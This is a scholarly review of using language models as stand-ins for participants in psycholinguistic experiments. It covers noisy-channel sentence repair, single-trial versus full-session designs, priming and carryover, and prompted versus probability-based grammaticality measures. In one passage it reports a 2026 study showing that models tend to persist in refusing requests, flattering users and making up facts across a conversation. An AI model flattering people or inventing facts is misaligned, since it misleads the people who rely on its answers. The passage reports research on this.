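The second term explains why grammar should matter. The implausible DO sentence above differs from a plausible PO sentence by one missing "to". The implausible PO sentence "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" differs from a plausible DO sentence by one extra "to". Someone is more likely to leave out "to" by mistake than to add it, because an added word could be any word in the language. Readers should therefore repair the DO sentence more often, and the 2013 experiments found that they do.

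Cai and colleagues took 20 items from that study and asked after each sentence whether the daughter had received something or someone. They counted a "yes" as a nonliteral reading. ChatGPT gave nonliteral readings to 92 percent of the implausible DO sentences and 56 percent of the implausible PO sentences. Vicuna gave them to 54 and 47 percent, which did not differ reliably.

Cai and colleagues had individual responses from the 2013 participants, so they could compare the models with people directly. People gave nonliteral readings to 45 percent of the implausible sentences, ChatGPT to 74 percent and Vicuna to 50 percent. Vicuna's overall rate was therefore closer to the human rate, even though ChatGPT showed the human pattern and Vicuna did not. The difference between the two structures was also reliably larger in ChatGPT than in people.

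However, Vicuna's 50 percent rate of nonliteral answers for implausible sentences is probably better evidence of unreliable comprehension than of humanlike repair. Vicuna also gave the nonliteral answer for 37 percent of the *plausible* sentences, which needed no repair, while ChatGPT did so for 3 percent. A model that often answers simple questions wrongly will come near 50 percent on a yes/no task regardless of how it handles implausible sentences.

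The two models also received different information. Gibson and colleagues predicted that people would repair more sentences when the communication was noisier and fewer when odd meanings were common, and their experiments supported both predictions. The noise came from errors in the filler sentences, so people's answers depended partly on the rest of the session. ChatGPT received its items among 40 fillers and other implausible sentences, while Vicuna received only one sentence and so had no basis for judging how error-prone the writer was.

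Cai and colleagues infer from ChatGPT's results that it has something like a human estimate of how likely each kind of error is. The responses don't justify that inference, because psychologists still disagree about what people are doing. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, describes a competing explanation, in which readers sometimes process a sentence superficially and miss the problem. He proposes that both processes occur within the same person. A model could reproduce the human answers through either process or through a different one.

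Newer models' answers to such sentences also depend on what else the models have to do. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) compared models that only had to interpret a sentence with models that also had to do arithmetic. With the extra task, the models more often rejected the literal meaning of implausible sentences. The sentences that GPT-4o often got wrong under these conditions included passives. People in the 2013 study, who had no second task, usually read implausible passives such as "The girl was kicked by the ball" literally, because it would take errors in two words, rather than one, to produce them from a plausible sentence. GPT-4o's mistakes are therefore hard to explain as corrections of likely errors.

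### How the procedure departed from the human studies

Most of the human averages that Cai and colleagues compared with their results came from papers published between 1998 and 2017. They recruited no new participants, though a later benchmark did collect new human responses. Cai and colleagues also changed some of the materials. For example, their experiment on inferences followed one study's design but adapted its passages from another. They warn that the human averages are only a rough guide where they modified the stimuli.

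The two experiments on dialect required the largest change. The human participants had *heard* words or definitions in a British or an American accent and had to work out from the accent where the speaker came from. Neither model accepted speech at the time, so the simulated partner typed an introduction instead. The American version named the speaker's dialect, country, city and university:

> "I am from the USA. I am now living in New York ..."

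Both models adjusted to the partner's dialect more than people had. In discussing the meanings of words like *bonnet*, Cai and colleagues note that people had to infer the dialect, while the models were told it outright. The larger effect may therefore come from a stronger cue, and a fair comparison would need people who read the same introduction as the models.

In the experiment on inferences, the researchers also discarded "don't know" answers, which made up 42 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 44 percent of Vicuna's. The percentages in the table describe only the remaining responses. In the *bonnet* experiment, the researchers discarded 40 percent of Vicuna's data, mostly because its associates fitted neither the British nor the American meaning. The remaining answers can show a clear effect even if a model often avoids the question, but they are a selected part of its behavior.

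For four of the 12 experiments, the researchers had individual human responses, so they could test whether the size of the effect differed between people and models. These were the experiment on implausible sentences, the two on dialect, and the one on choosing between short and long words. In the word-choice experiment, ChatGPT is counted as failing to replicate the human effect because its rise from 20 to 26 percent was not significant. But the size of its effect did not differ reliably from the human one. In both contexts, however, ChatGPT clearly chose short words much less often than people did.

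Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of predictability. ChatGPT may have a general aversion to short forms, or splitting words into tokens may hide the relationship between the short and long forms. GPT-4 splits *roach* into "ro" and "ach" but *cockroach* into "cock" and "roach", so the two forms share no token. Tokens may also explain a success, even if the model doesn't represent how a name sounds, because endings like the "ad" in *Pelcrad* may occur more often in men's names.

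Cai and colleagues concede that their choice of 12 tasks might seem arbitrary and might favor tasks that language models are naturally good at. In larger collections of psychological experiments, the success rate has varied with the type of effect. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of published main effects in recent large-scale replications, but only 46 to 63 percent of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The lexical boost is an interaction, and a set with more interactions would probably have been harder. The result of 10 out of 12 therefore can't be used as an estimate for psycholinguistics as a whole.

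### Why ChatGPT and Vicuna are hard to compare

Cai and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's higher score mainly to its size. Vicuna had 13 billion parameters, while GPT-3.5 was rumored to have 175 billion. They add that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback.

But ChatGPT had also gone through many trials in each conversation, and Vicuna through only one. Access to ChatGPT was unreliable at the time, so the researchers used long conversations to reduce the number they had to start. In the experiment on inferences, for example, ChatGPT was given 24 fillers that called for the answer "no" alongside the items that invited "yes", while Vicuna was given no fillers. This difference in procedure could partly explain the results of any of the three experiments in which only ChatGPT showed the human pattern.

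Size is still a plausible explanation, because other researchers have found similar differences between models given the same procedure. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to replicate six of the nine, while a 72-billion-parameter one replicated seven. In psycholinguistics, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) gave people and models the same comprehension questions about garden-path sentences. Within a family of models, the stronger ones tended to be more like people. Neither study can show how much of the gap between ChatGPT and Vicuna came from size and how much from the conversations.

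Two models are also too few to support broad conclusions, and a company can withdraw a model at any time. Both concerns shaped *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which revisits an experiment on whether readers keep track of a character's mistaken belief. The original researchers had tested a single OpenAI model that is no longer available. The new study used 41 models whose weights anyone can download, and compared the size of the human effect with the full range of effects across the models. It could also predict people's individual responses, because the original researchers had published them. Cai and colleagues lacked such data for most of their experiments.

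### Four studies of verbs of motion

In a second set of replications, the researchers did collect their own human data. *Using AI to Replicate Human Experimental Results* (Illán Castillo and Valenzuela, 2025) examines how verbs of motion acquire emotional meaning when people use them to talk about time. Hours can *fly by* or *drag on*, and the choice of verb suggests whether someone enjoyed them. The researchers ran four studies on English speakers, then gave a model the same tasks with the same prompts. They call the model GPT-4 when discussing the correlations, but ChatGPT o1, a later reasoning model, when describing each test.

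In Study 1, 59 people read 15 sentences such as "The hours crawled by that afternoon" and rated each from 1 to 7 on nine questions, including how fast time was passing and how much the speaker was getting done. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at .73. Most differences were below one point, but the verb *race* was an exception. The model and the human average were 3.9 points apart on whether "Our dinner together raced by" suggests that something is about to happen.

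Study 2 compared literal and metaphorical uses of ten verbs, such as "The snail inched by" and "The hours inched by". Forty-six people rated how negative or positive each sentence was, from 1 to 9. People rated sentences with slow verbs 0.95 points more negative when they were about time, and the model rated them 0.86 points more negative. Both rated sentences with fast verbs more positive when they were about time. The correlation was .96, the highest of the four studies.

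Studies 3 and 4 used forced choices, with 32 students in each. In Study 3 they chose one of two verbs to fill a gap in a sentence, such as whether a tedious week went "limping along" or "flying by". In Study 4 they chose between a positive and a negative emoji. In both studies the model always picked the option most people had picked.

To compare the strength of these preferences, Illán Castillo and Valenzuela asked the model to give a probability for each option and compared it with the percentage of people who chose that option. The model's preferences were usually weaker. In one sentence, every participant preferred "zoom" to "crawl", but the model gave "zoom" a probability of only 80 percent. The model stated these probabilities when asked, whereas the researchers could have measured its response distribution by running the task many times. They suspect that the request was artificial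 and pushed the model to give the less preferred option some probability.

The correlation for the emoji task was .69, and it rose to .73 after the researchers removed two emojis that the model had trouble identifying. The increase helps explain where the disagreement came from, but .69 is the better measure of how well the model could replace participants, because someone without human data would not have known which emojis to remove. The abstract gives a range of .73 to .96, which leaves out the original .69.

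The design has a clear advantage over that of Cai and colleagues, because people and the model answered the same questions about the same sentences. But it is weaker in other respects. The paper does not report how many runs produced the model's answers, so readers cannot tell whether another run would have given similar ones.

### What a correlation of ratings can establish

Illán Castillo and Valenzuela used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two sets of ratings. Each set is first turned into ranks. When there are no ties, the formula is:

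ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *d* is the difference between a sentence's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a ρ near 0 means they are unrelated.

Because the correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, it can be high even when the ratings themselves differ greatly. Suppose people rate three sentences 2, 4 and 6, and a model rates them 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The correlation is perfect, although people's ratings are much more spread out than the model's. The ratings also differed in Study 2, where people gave slow verbs in literal sentences an average of 4.56, just below the midpoint of the scale, while the model gave them 3.14. This means that people rated verbs such as *crawl* and *limp* as hardly negative without the metaphor, while the model rated them as clearly negative.

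A correlation can also be high because the items fall into obvious groups. Imagine ten sentences, five with slow verbs that people rate low and five with fast verbs that people rate high. A model that separates the slow verbs from the fast ones, but orders the sentences randomly within each group, will reach a correlation of about .76 on average, slightly above the result of Study 1. Study 2 had seven slow verbs and three fast ones, each in two contexts. If the human ratings of these four groups did not overlap, a model that ranked the groups correctly, but ordered the sentences randomly within each, would average about .91 across the 20 sentences.

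The correlations are still informative. The central hypothesis was that speed determines the emotional tone, and a model that separates fast verbs from slow ones in the same way as people has reproduced that finding. Illán Castillo and Valenzuela also take the correlation of .96 as a sign that the model captures subtle distinctions between items. To support that, they would need to report the correlations *within* each group of verbs, where the contrast between fast and slow verbs can't account for them.

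A correlation across items can show a difference between models that a comparison of conditions misses. In Cai and colleagues' experiment on sounds and shapes, ChatGPT and Vicuna both gave more "round" answers to round-sounding words, so both count as successes. But when the researchers compared each model's rates for 18 individual words with human rates, the correlation was .85 for ChatGPT and only a nonsignificant .18 for Vicuna. Vicuna reproduced the average difference but showed little sign of agreeing with people about particular words.

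Illán Castillo and Valenzuela conclude that the model alone would have led them to the same findings, and propose extending the work from 15 sentences to 200. They expect the results would either confirm the existing explanation or reveal new mechanisms. But the model's ratings of the new sentences could also differ from people's. The researchers noticed the discrepancy with *race*, one of the 15 verbs, only because they had human ratings to compare. Agreement on the first 15 sentences is weak evidence of agreement on the other 185, particularly as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small changes of wording can make models' responses differ from people's.

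## Should the model see one trial or the whole session?

In Cai and colleagues' 12 experiments, ChatGPT answered many trials in each conversation and Vicuna answered only one. This choice of design can roughly double the size of an effect. Neither design puts a model in a participant's position, because a single trial gives it no earlier trials to draw on, while a whole session gives it a word-for-word record of them, which no participant has.

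### What the model receives at trial 20

A language model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the researcher's software has to resend the whole conversation with each new trial. Duan and colleagues print the messages their software sends in an experiment where models complete sentences about people with invented names. The request for trial 20 begins with a system message, which gives the model its role as a participant in a psycholinguistic experiment. The instructions and the model's agreement to follow them come next, then the first 19 fragments, each followed by the sentence the model wrote in response, and finally the 20th fragment. The model processes all 42 messages, including any odd sentence it wrote on an earlier trial, before it writes its next answer.

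This record does not fade for the model. Oh and Linzen (2025) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that a Transformer represents each word by taking a weighted average over all the words before it, and that the result does not decay with time as human memory does. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) adds that Transformers, unlike the older recurrent networks, have no built-in preference for recent words.

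A person at trial 20 has probably forgotten most of the exact wording of the first 19 trials. Many studies have found that human memory fades according to a power law, in which the number of items a person can recall after a time *t* is proportional to

t^(−d)

where *d* is a constant that sets the rate of forgetting. If *d* were 0.5, a person would recall half as much after four minutes as after one, and a quarter as much after 16. Most of the loss comes early, but some memory lasts a long time.

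*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) measured how much this difference matters. One hundred people read short passages that repeated without a break, one word every 400 milliseconds, and occasionally had to predict the next word. GPT-2 predicted the same words. For one passage shown three times, the correlation between how easily people and GPT-2 predicted each word was .87 on the first presentation, .24 on the second and .05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single presentation. Verbatim repetition is an extreme case, since the items of an experiment normally differ, but it shows that a model's record of earlier text can be a poor substitute for a person's memory of it.

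Earlier trials do affect people, though. Structural priming can persist across ten intervening sentences, and people's standards can shift as they work through a list. In *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (2024), for example, participants' acceptability ratings generally fell over the course of the experiment. An average human rating therefore partly reflects the effects of the session, which a model cannot reproduce if it rates each sentence in a new conversation.

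### What each design can test

Running each trial separately is the better way to measure the effect of a single stimulus. Each response then depends only on the instructions and the trial, so no earlier item can distort it. This design can even test priming if the prime is part of the trial. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven base models prompts that contained only a prime sentence and the beginning of a target, such as "The lawyer saved the ...". The models produced more PO completions after PO primes and more DO completions after DO primes.

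A single trial cannot show effects that build up over a session, such as whether a model improves with practice, adapts to a writer who makes many errors, or carries a structure over from one item to the next. A multiple-trials-per-run design can test all of these, and it preserves the lists and trial order of the human study. But every response then depends on whatever carries over from earlier trials as well as on its own condition.

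Long runs also use more tokens. If each trial and its answer take 50 tokens, 32 separate runs use 1,600 tokens, plus the instructions each time. A single run of 32 trials uses about 26,400, because the software resends all the earlier trials with each new one. Duan and colleagues' software can request many independent answers to a single-trial prompt at once, but it turns this option off in longer runs, where each answer would start a separate branch of the conversation.

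The design also determines whether the researcher needs fillers, which separate the experimental items and obscure patterns across them. A run with one trial doesn't need fillers because it contains only one item. In a run with many trials, dropping the fillers puts the target of one item directly before the prime of the next, and by trial 20 the model has 19 examples of the same construction in its context.

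Even in single-trial runs, researchers can safely drop the fillers only if they had no further role in the human study. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments on implausible sentences, the fillers containing errors did have a further role.

### The same experiment in both designs

People use more feminine pronouns for the invented name *Pelcra* than for *Pelcrad*. Duan and colleagues ran this experiment on models in two ways, showing them either one trial or the whole session. They used 16 items and tested three post-trained models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and Vicuna 1.5 with 13 billion. The table shows feminine pronouns as a proportion of all masculine and feminine pronouns in the models' completions.

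| Model | Design | Vowel-ending names | Consonant-ending names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Many trials per run | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | One trial per run | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2 | Many trials per run | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2 | One trial per run | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna | Many trials per run | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Vicuna | One trial per run | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

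All six differences are in the human direction and highly significant, so a researcher who only wanted to know whether the effect exists would reach the same answer with either design. But with one trial per run, the effect was about twice as large in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, and somewhat larger in Vicuna.

These figures also show the risk of comparing models across designs, as the 12-experiment study did. The effect was 0.30 for GPT-3.5 with many trials per run and 0.29 for Vicuna with one trial per run, so the two models look alike. Within either design, though, GPT-3.5 had the larger effect.

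Effects may be smaller in long runs because models tend to reuse pronouns that are already in the conversation. Both kinds of name appear in random order, so this reuse would make the pronoun rates in the two conditions more similar. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 fairly well. In long runs, it used feminine pronouns much more often for consonant-ending names and slightly less often for vowel-ending names. The explanation fits the other two models less well, since Llama-2 used fewer feminine pronouns overall in long runs and Vicuna used more.

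But the two experiments differed in more than carryover. In the long runs, the researchers gave the instructions once, at the start. They said that the fragments were unrelated, told the model to add nothing else, and asked whether it agreed. In the single-trial runs, they put shorter instructions in the same message as the fragment, left out both of these points, and did not ask for the model's agreement. They also limited answers to 80 tokens only in the long runs. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

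A researcher could run a cleaner test within the long runs by comparing the first trial of each run with later ones. The wording stays the same, the order is random, and only the first trial has no earlier trials in the context.

Duan and colleagues also checked whether the same items produced large effects in both designs. The correlation across items was .82 for GPT-3.5, .71 for Vicuna and .50 for Llama-2. With only 16 items, a correlation of .50 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

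In a third experiment, the researchers gave the models only the fragments, without instructions, and recorded the probabilities of *he*, *his*, *she* and *her* as the next word. Feminine pronouns again had a larger share after names ending in a vowel, about 43 percent compared with 16 percent after names ending in a consonant, in both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The paper describes the same trend for Vicuna but seems to print that model's two averages in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5, the researchers could obtain only the five most probable tokens, so they assigned a probability of zero to any pronoun outside the top five.

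### How earlier trials carry over

*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) showed that earlier sentences can overturn a model's grammatical preferences. The researchers took standard matched pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, put up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before both members of each pair, and measured how this changed the rate at which models preferred the acceptable one. They tested GPT-2 and five base models from Meta's OPT family, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters.

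The effect depended on what the added sentences were like:

| Sentences placed before the pair | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, testing the same grammatical rule | Up to 20 points higher |
| Unacceptable, breaking the same rule | More than 70 points lower in the largest model |
| Unacceptable, breaking other rules | Up to 20 points lower |
| Unrelated text from Wikipedia | No significant change |

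After a long series of sentences that all broke the same rule, the largest model preferred the unacceptable sentence in most pairs. Shared words and similar grammatical relations explained only a small part of the changes, so the researchers concluded that the models were picking up the pattern of acceptability itself from the context.

Many human experiments on grammar mix acceptable and unacceptable sentences of the same type, so a long run of such materials could easily alter what the researcher wants to measure. The Wikipedia result suggests that unrelated fillers do no harm. But Sinha and colleagues did not mix fillers with related items in one context, so the result does not show that fillers cancel the influence of earlier related items, which are still in the text, only further back.

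In a long session, the context also contains the model's own answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how well a model's previous behavior predicts its next, using behaviors such as refusing a request, flattering the user or making up facts. For each behavior, it estimated the probability that a model that had just shown the behavior would show it again, and the probability that a model that had not shown it would again not show it. If earlier answers had no influence, these two probabilities would add up to 1. For example, a model that refuses 30 percent of requests regardless of what came before has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The average sum was 1.31, and it was highest for refusals. The study did not test sentence completion or grammar judgments, but a tendency to continue as before would matter in any experiment with repeated trials.

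### Repeating a word after 1 to 15 trials

If earlier trials affected models the way they affect people, long runs would still be the natural choice for a replication. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested whether they do, using repetition priming, the benefit of having recently processed the same word. They tested seven base models and eight post-trained models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most came in pairs of the same size and family. They also ran matching experiments with people.

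In the first experiment, the task was to classify nouns such as *tiger* and *bus* as living or nonliving. Each of 182 nouns appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 filler trials between one appearance and the next. The researchers started a new context for each noun, so no other target word could interfere. They measured how strongly a model favored the right answer:

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

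The priming effect is the margin at a later appearance minus the margin at the first, so a positive value means that repetition helped. Forty people classified ten of the same nouns while the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy.

The second experiment used sentences that many words could complete, such as "James had to see his doctor about his ...", where the target was *rash*. Each of 21 target words appeared in four different sentences, separated by 1, 3 or 7 fillers. Here the priming effect was the increase in the target word's log probability. Another 38 people read sentences containing the target words and later completed other sentences in which those words would fit.

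| | Base models | Post-trained models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nouns: change by the fourth appearance | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 | From 648 to 539 ms; from 92.3% to 97.1% correct |
| Effect of more trials in between | None | Less benefit in five of eight models | Less benefit in speed |
| Completing sentences: change after three exposures | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 | Target word produced in 41.7% of trials, up from 11.2% |
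| Effect of more trials in between | None | Less benefit in six of eight models | Less benefit |

The base models benefited as much after 15 intervening trials as after one. The post-trained models benefited less overall, and in most of them the benefit shrank as the gap grew. Repeating a noun made two of them, versions of Mistral and Qwen 2.5, less confident in the right answer, but this reversal did not occur in the sentence task. People's benefit also shrank with the gap, but it never reversed. After seven intervening trials, they still produced the target word 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent when they had not read it beforehand.

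Ren and Wang compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the classification task, the benefit was about the same in all four base models. In the post-trained models, it fell from +3.78 at 1.5 billion parameters to +2.31 at 7 billion and −4.14 at 14 billion. So a model's size and training both affect how a long run changes its answers.

When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots but left the words in place, the base models kept only about 15 percent of their benefit. Seven of the eight post-trained models now did worse on repeated words, and the eighth did so at the longer gaps. Showing a model the earlier stimuli without its answers is therefore not a safe compromise between the two designs.

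Ren and Wang also tested how the models retrieve earlier words by disabling ten attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier positions in the text. They chose the heads whose attention to a word's previous appearances best predicted priming. Disabling them reduced the benefit from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of LLaMA 3, but barely changed it in the post-trained version, from 2.05 to 1.97.

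Ren and Wang describe base models as processing repeated words automatically and post-trained models as processing them in a controlled way, terms that psychologists use for human attention. The data do not require that interpretation because, as the paper acknowledges, post-training may simply teach models to avoid repetition.

Practice may also account for part of the benefit. Each noun started a new context, so the model had no completed trials in its context when the noun first appeared, but several when it appeared again. A follow-up test with the base version of LLaMA 3 gives some idea of how much this matters. After the researchers swapped the labels for the two categories, the average margin was 5.02 for words the model had already classified and 4.02 for new words, so having classified a word before added only 1.00 in that test. The human results have the same problem, because people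 also get faster with practice and their memory can't be reset between words.

These problems make the size of the priming effects uncertain, but they do not explain why the gap affected people and most post-trained models but not base models. Both kinds of model have the full text of the conversation, so the difference must lie in how they use it. If a researcher copies a human session exactly, carryover will therefore last too long in a base model and may fade or even reverse in a post-trained one.

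One remedy is to make the model forget. Vaidya and colleagues added a preference for recent words to one layer of GPT-2. The strength of this preference declined according to a power law, and they fitted it to human predictions for one passage. This made GPT-2's predictions for other repeated passages more like people's. The method requires access to the model's internals, and its benefits may not extend to other measures. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* found that models trained with a fading memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse. Researchers who can only reach a model through a company's interface can still shorten the conversation, as MindGym does by showing a model only its last six records, but this produces a sudden cutoff instead of gradual forgetting.

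### A full session with training and fillers

In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) kept nearly all the parts of a human session. The neglect-zero effect is people's tendency to overlook cases where a sentence is true because there is nothing of the relevant kind. For example, "Fewer than three of the circles are red" is true of a picture with no red circles, but people tend to infer that some circles are red.

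The experiment, which Klochowicz and colleagues first ran with people, uses priming to test for this. On each trial, participants choose which of two pictures matches a sentence. Some primes force them to accept an "empty" picture, such as one without red circles, because the other picture clearly does not match. On the target trial, they see another empty picture beside a covered one, and they should choose the covered one only if the visible picture does not match. If the prime has made them consider empty cases, they should accept the visible picture more often.

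Tanaka and colleagues turned the pictures into verbal descriptions. Each session began with instructions and eight training trials with the correct answers. The next 240 trials formed 48 items, each with three fillers, a prime and a target. The fillers separated each target from the next prime and tested whether the model could do the task at all. The researchers discarded every session with less than 75 percent of the fillers correct, much as they would discard an inattentive participant.

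This rule excluded many sessions. Each model completed 320 sessions, 80 for each of four types of prime. Every session from the three smaller Gemma 3 models failed, as did 192 from the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 nano passed every time. If each trial had been run in a separate conversation, the researchers could still have measured accuracy on fillers, but they could not have used it to decide which sessions to keep.

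None of the three remaining models showed the human pattern. GPT-5 nano accepted the empty picture on about 99 percent of target trials, so priming could hardly raise the rate. After primes with the phrase "at most two", which invites the same inference as the target, Llama 4 accepted the empty picture 74 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people. When a filler replaced the prime, both accepted it about 49 percent of the time. But being forced to choose an empty picture made Llama 4 *less* likely to accept one on the next trial, whereas it makes people more likely to. The largest Gemma model showed the same reversal, although the researchers judged their regression analysis of that model inappropriate.

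Llama 4's answers also drifted. Tanaka and colleagues included each item's position in the session in their statistical analysis and found that, over time, Llama 4 accepted more empty pictures with one type of prime and fewer with two others. Single trials would have hidden this drift. But the long session makes the reversed priming harder to interpret, because the reversal could come from the prime itself or from a more general tendency to avoid repeating recent answers. Running each prime and its target in a separate conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

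### Giving people a single trial as well

Researchers can also remove the mismatch by giving each human participant a single trial. The paraphrase study described earlier did this, and so did a later benchmark of how humanlike models are. People and models then get the same instructions, and neither has had any practice.

The main drawback of giving each person only one item is the number of participants required. In Pickering and Branigan's first priming experiment, 36 people completed 32 items each, giving 1,152 responses. Collecting as many responses with one item per person would take 1,152 people. The original sessions took about 18 hours in total. Even if each new participant needed only two minutes to read the instructions and respond, the total would be about 38 hours, and the researchers would have to recruit and pay 32 times as many people.

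Each response would also be less informative. In the original experiment, every participant responded in every condition, so someone who generally preferred PO sentences raised the PO rate in all of them, and the differences between conditions were largely unaffected. If each person responded only once, these preferences would no longer cancel out, and the researchers would need still more participants to estimate the effect as precisely. Some participants would also misunderstand the task, with no practice trials to correct them.

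Using single trials changes what an experiment measures for people as well as for models. It tests whether an effect occurs the first time someone encounters the task. Some published effects may be weaker or absent under those conditions, so a model that fails to show an effect in a single trial may not differ from people.

A cheaper way to find out is to reanalyze existing human data. If the original researchers recorded trial order, others can check whether the effect was present at the start of the session or grew as it went on. A study with 36 participants has only 36 first trials, too few for a firm answer, but the first several trials from each person, or the combined data of several studies, may be enough.

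## Which output of the model counts as its answer?

When a participant judges a sentence, the researcher records which key they pressed. A language model has several outputs that could count as its judgment, and these can give different results for the same sentence. Using any one of them requires its own linking assumption about how that output relates to a judgment.

### One sentence, four measures

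In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy used sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The table gives invented results for four measures of whether a model rejects the version with "have".

| What the researcher records | Invented result for "Every child have studied" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The typed answer to "Is this a good sentence of English?" | "Yes" | Accepts it |
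| The probability of each answer word | "Yes" 0.60, "No" 0.30 | Accepts it |
| The probability of the whole sentence | Surprisal of 34 bits, below a cutoff of 40 | Accepts it |
| A comparison with "Every child has studied" | 34 bits against 29 | Rejects it |

A typed answer is a single sample, so another run could produce "No". The probabilities of the answer words remove that uncertainty and show how strong the preference is. They can also support a different verdict. Suppose that for the version with "has", the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.10. "Yes" is likelier than "No" for both sentences, but it is less probable for the ungrammatical one. A researcher who takes the likelier word as the answer will mark one of the two answers wrong, while one who compares the probability of "Yes" across the two sentences will find the right preference.

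A sentence's total surprisal is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on length and vocabulary as well as grammar. A cutoff of 32 bits would reject the sentence with "have", but it would also reject the grammatical "Every ocelot has yodelled", whose rare words might bring it to 50 bits. Comparing the two sentences of a matched pair avoids this problem. In the table, surprisal is 5 bits lower for the version with "has". A researcher can also make the comparison with a prompt, by showing the model both sentences and asking which is better.

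Hu and Levy compared direct and prompted measures on three OpenAI models and three of Google's Flan-T5 models. Their grammar tests used 735 sentence pairs. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences generally gave the best results. In every model that scored above chance, prompts that showed both sentences did better than prompts that showed only one. The prompted results correlated more weakly with the direct ones as the task and its prompt became less like plain word prediction.

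Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not good evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. To answer correctly, the model must also understand the question and report what it has learned.

### The dispute in PNAS

Two research groups applied these measures to the same grammatical phenomena and published opposite conclusions in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

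In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and ChatGPT. They chose eight phenomena, such as the order of adverbs, and used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They put the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" before each sentence and presented each sentence ten times, so each model gave 800 typed answers.

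| Model | Answered yes | Correct | Yes to grammatical sentences | Yes to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures because half the sentences were grammatical. The models were biased toward yes, though they differed widely in how often they said it. Their answers also depended very little on grammar, since each model said yes only 11 to 18 percentage points more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

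The models' answers to the same sentence changed from one presentation to the next about a fifth of the time. A model with a fixed preference could produce this much change. If it always has an 88 percent chance of answering yes and draws each answer independently, its answer will change 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21 percent of the time. The instability did not cause the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 75 to 85 percent.

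Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. They were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers to those sentences less often. Their accuracy also improved with repetition. But each person saw only the ten sentences for a single phenomenon, ten times each, which makes it easier to notice what is being tested, while the models received all eight phenomena mixed together. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed simple attention checks but did not require the models to pass any.

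In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows the grammar. They wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared the surprisals of the two. The models preferred the grammatical version in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was sentences with nested clauses, which people had also judged slightly worse than chance (47.1 percent correct).

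Surprisal also predicted the human answers. Fewer people tended to accept a sentence when its surprisal was higher relative to its partner's, with correlations of −.74 for davinci2 and −.67 for davinci3. Part of this correlation probably reflects the overall difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, rather than agreement about particular sentences.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For example, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had coded as ungrammatical. They then repeated the prompted task with the exact wording that people had seen, including the request to answer C or N. The bias toward yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

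In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this comparison applied different standards to people and models. People had judged single sentences, while the models got credit for ranking two, and more than half of the sentences were new. If surprisal measures grammaticality, they argued, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified 60 percent of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3, almost the same as the prompted accuracies of 59 and 56 percent.

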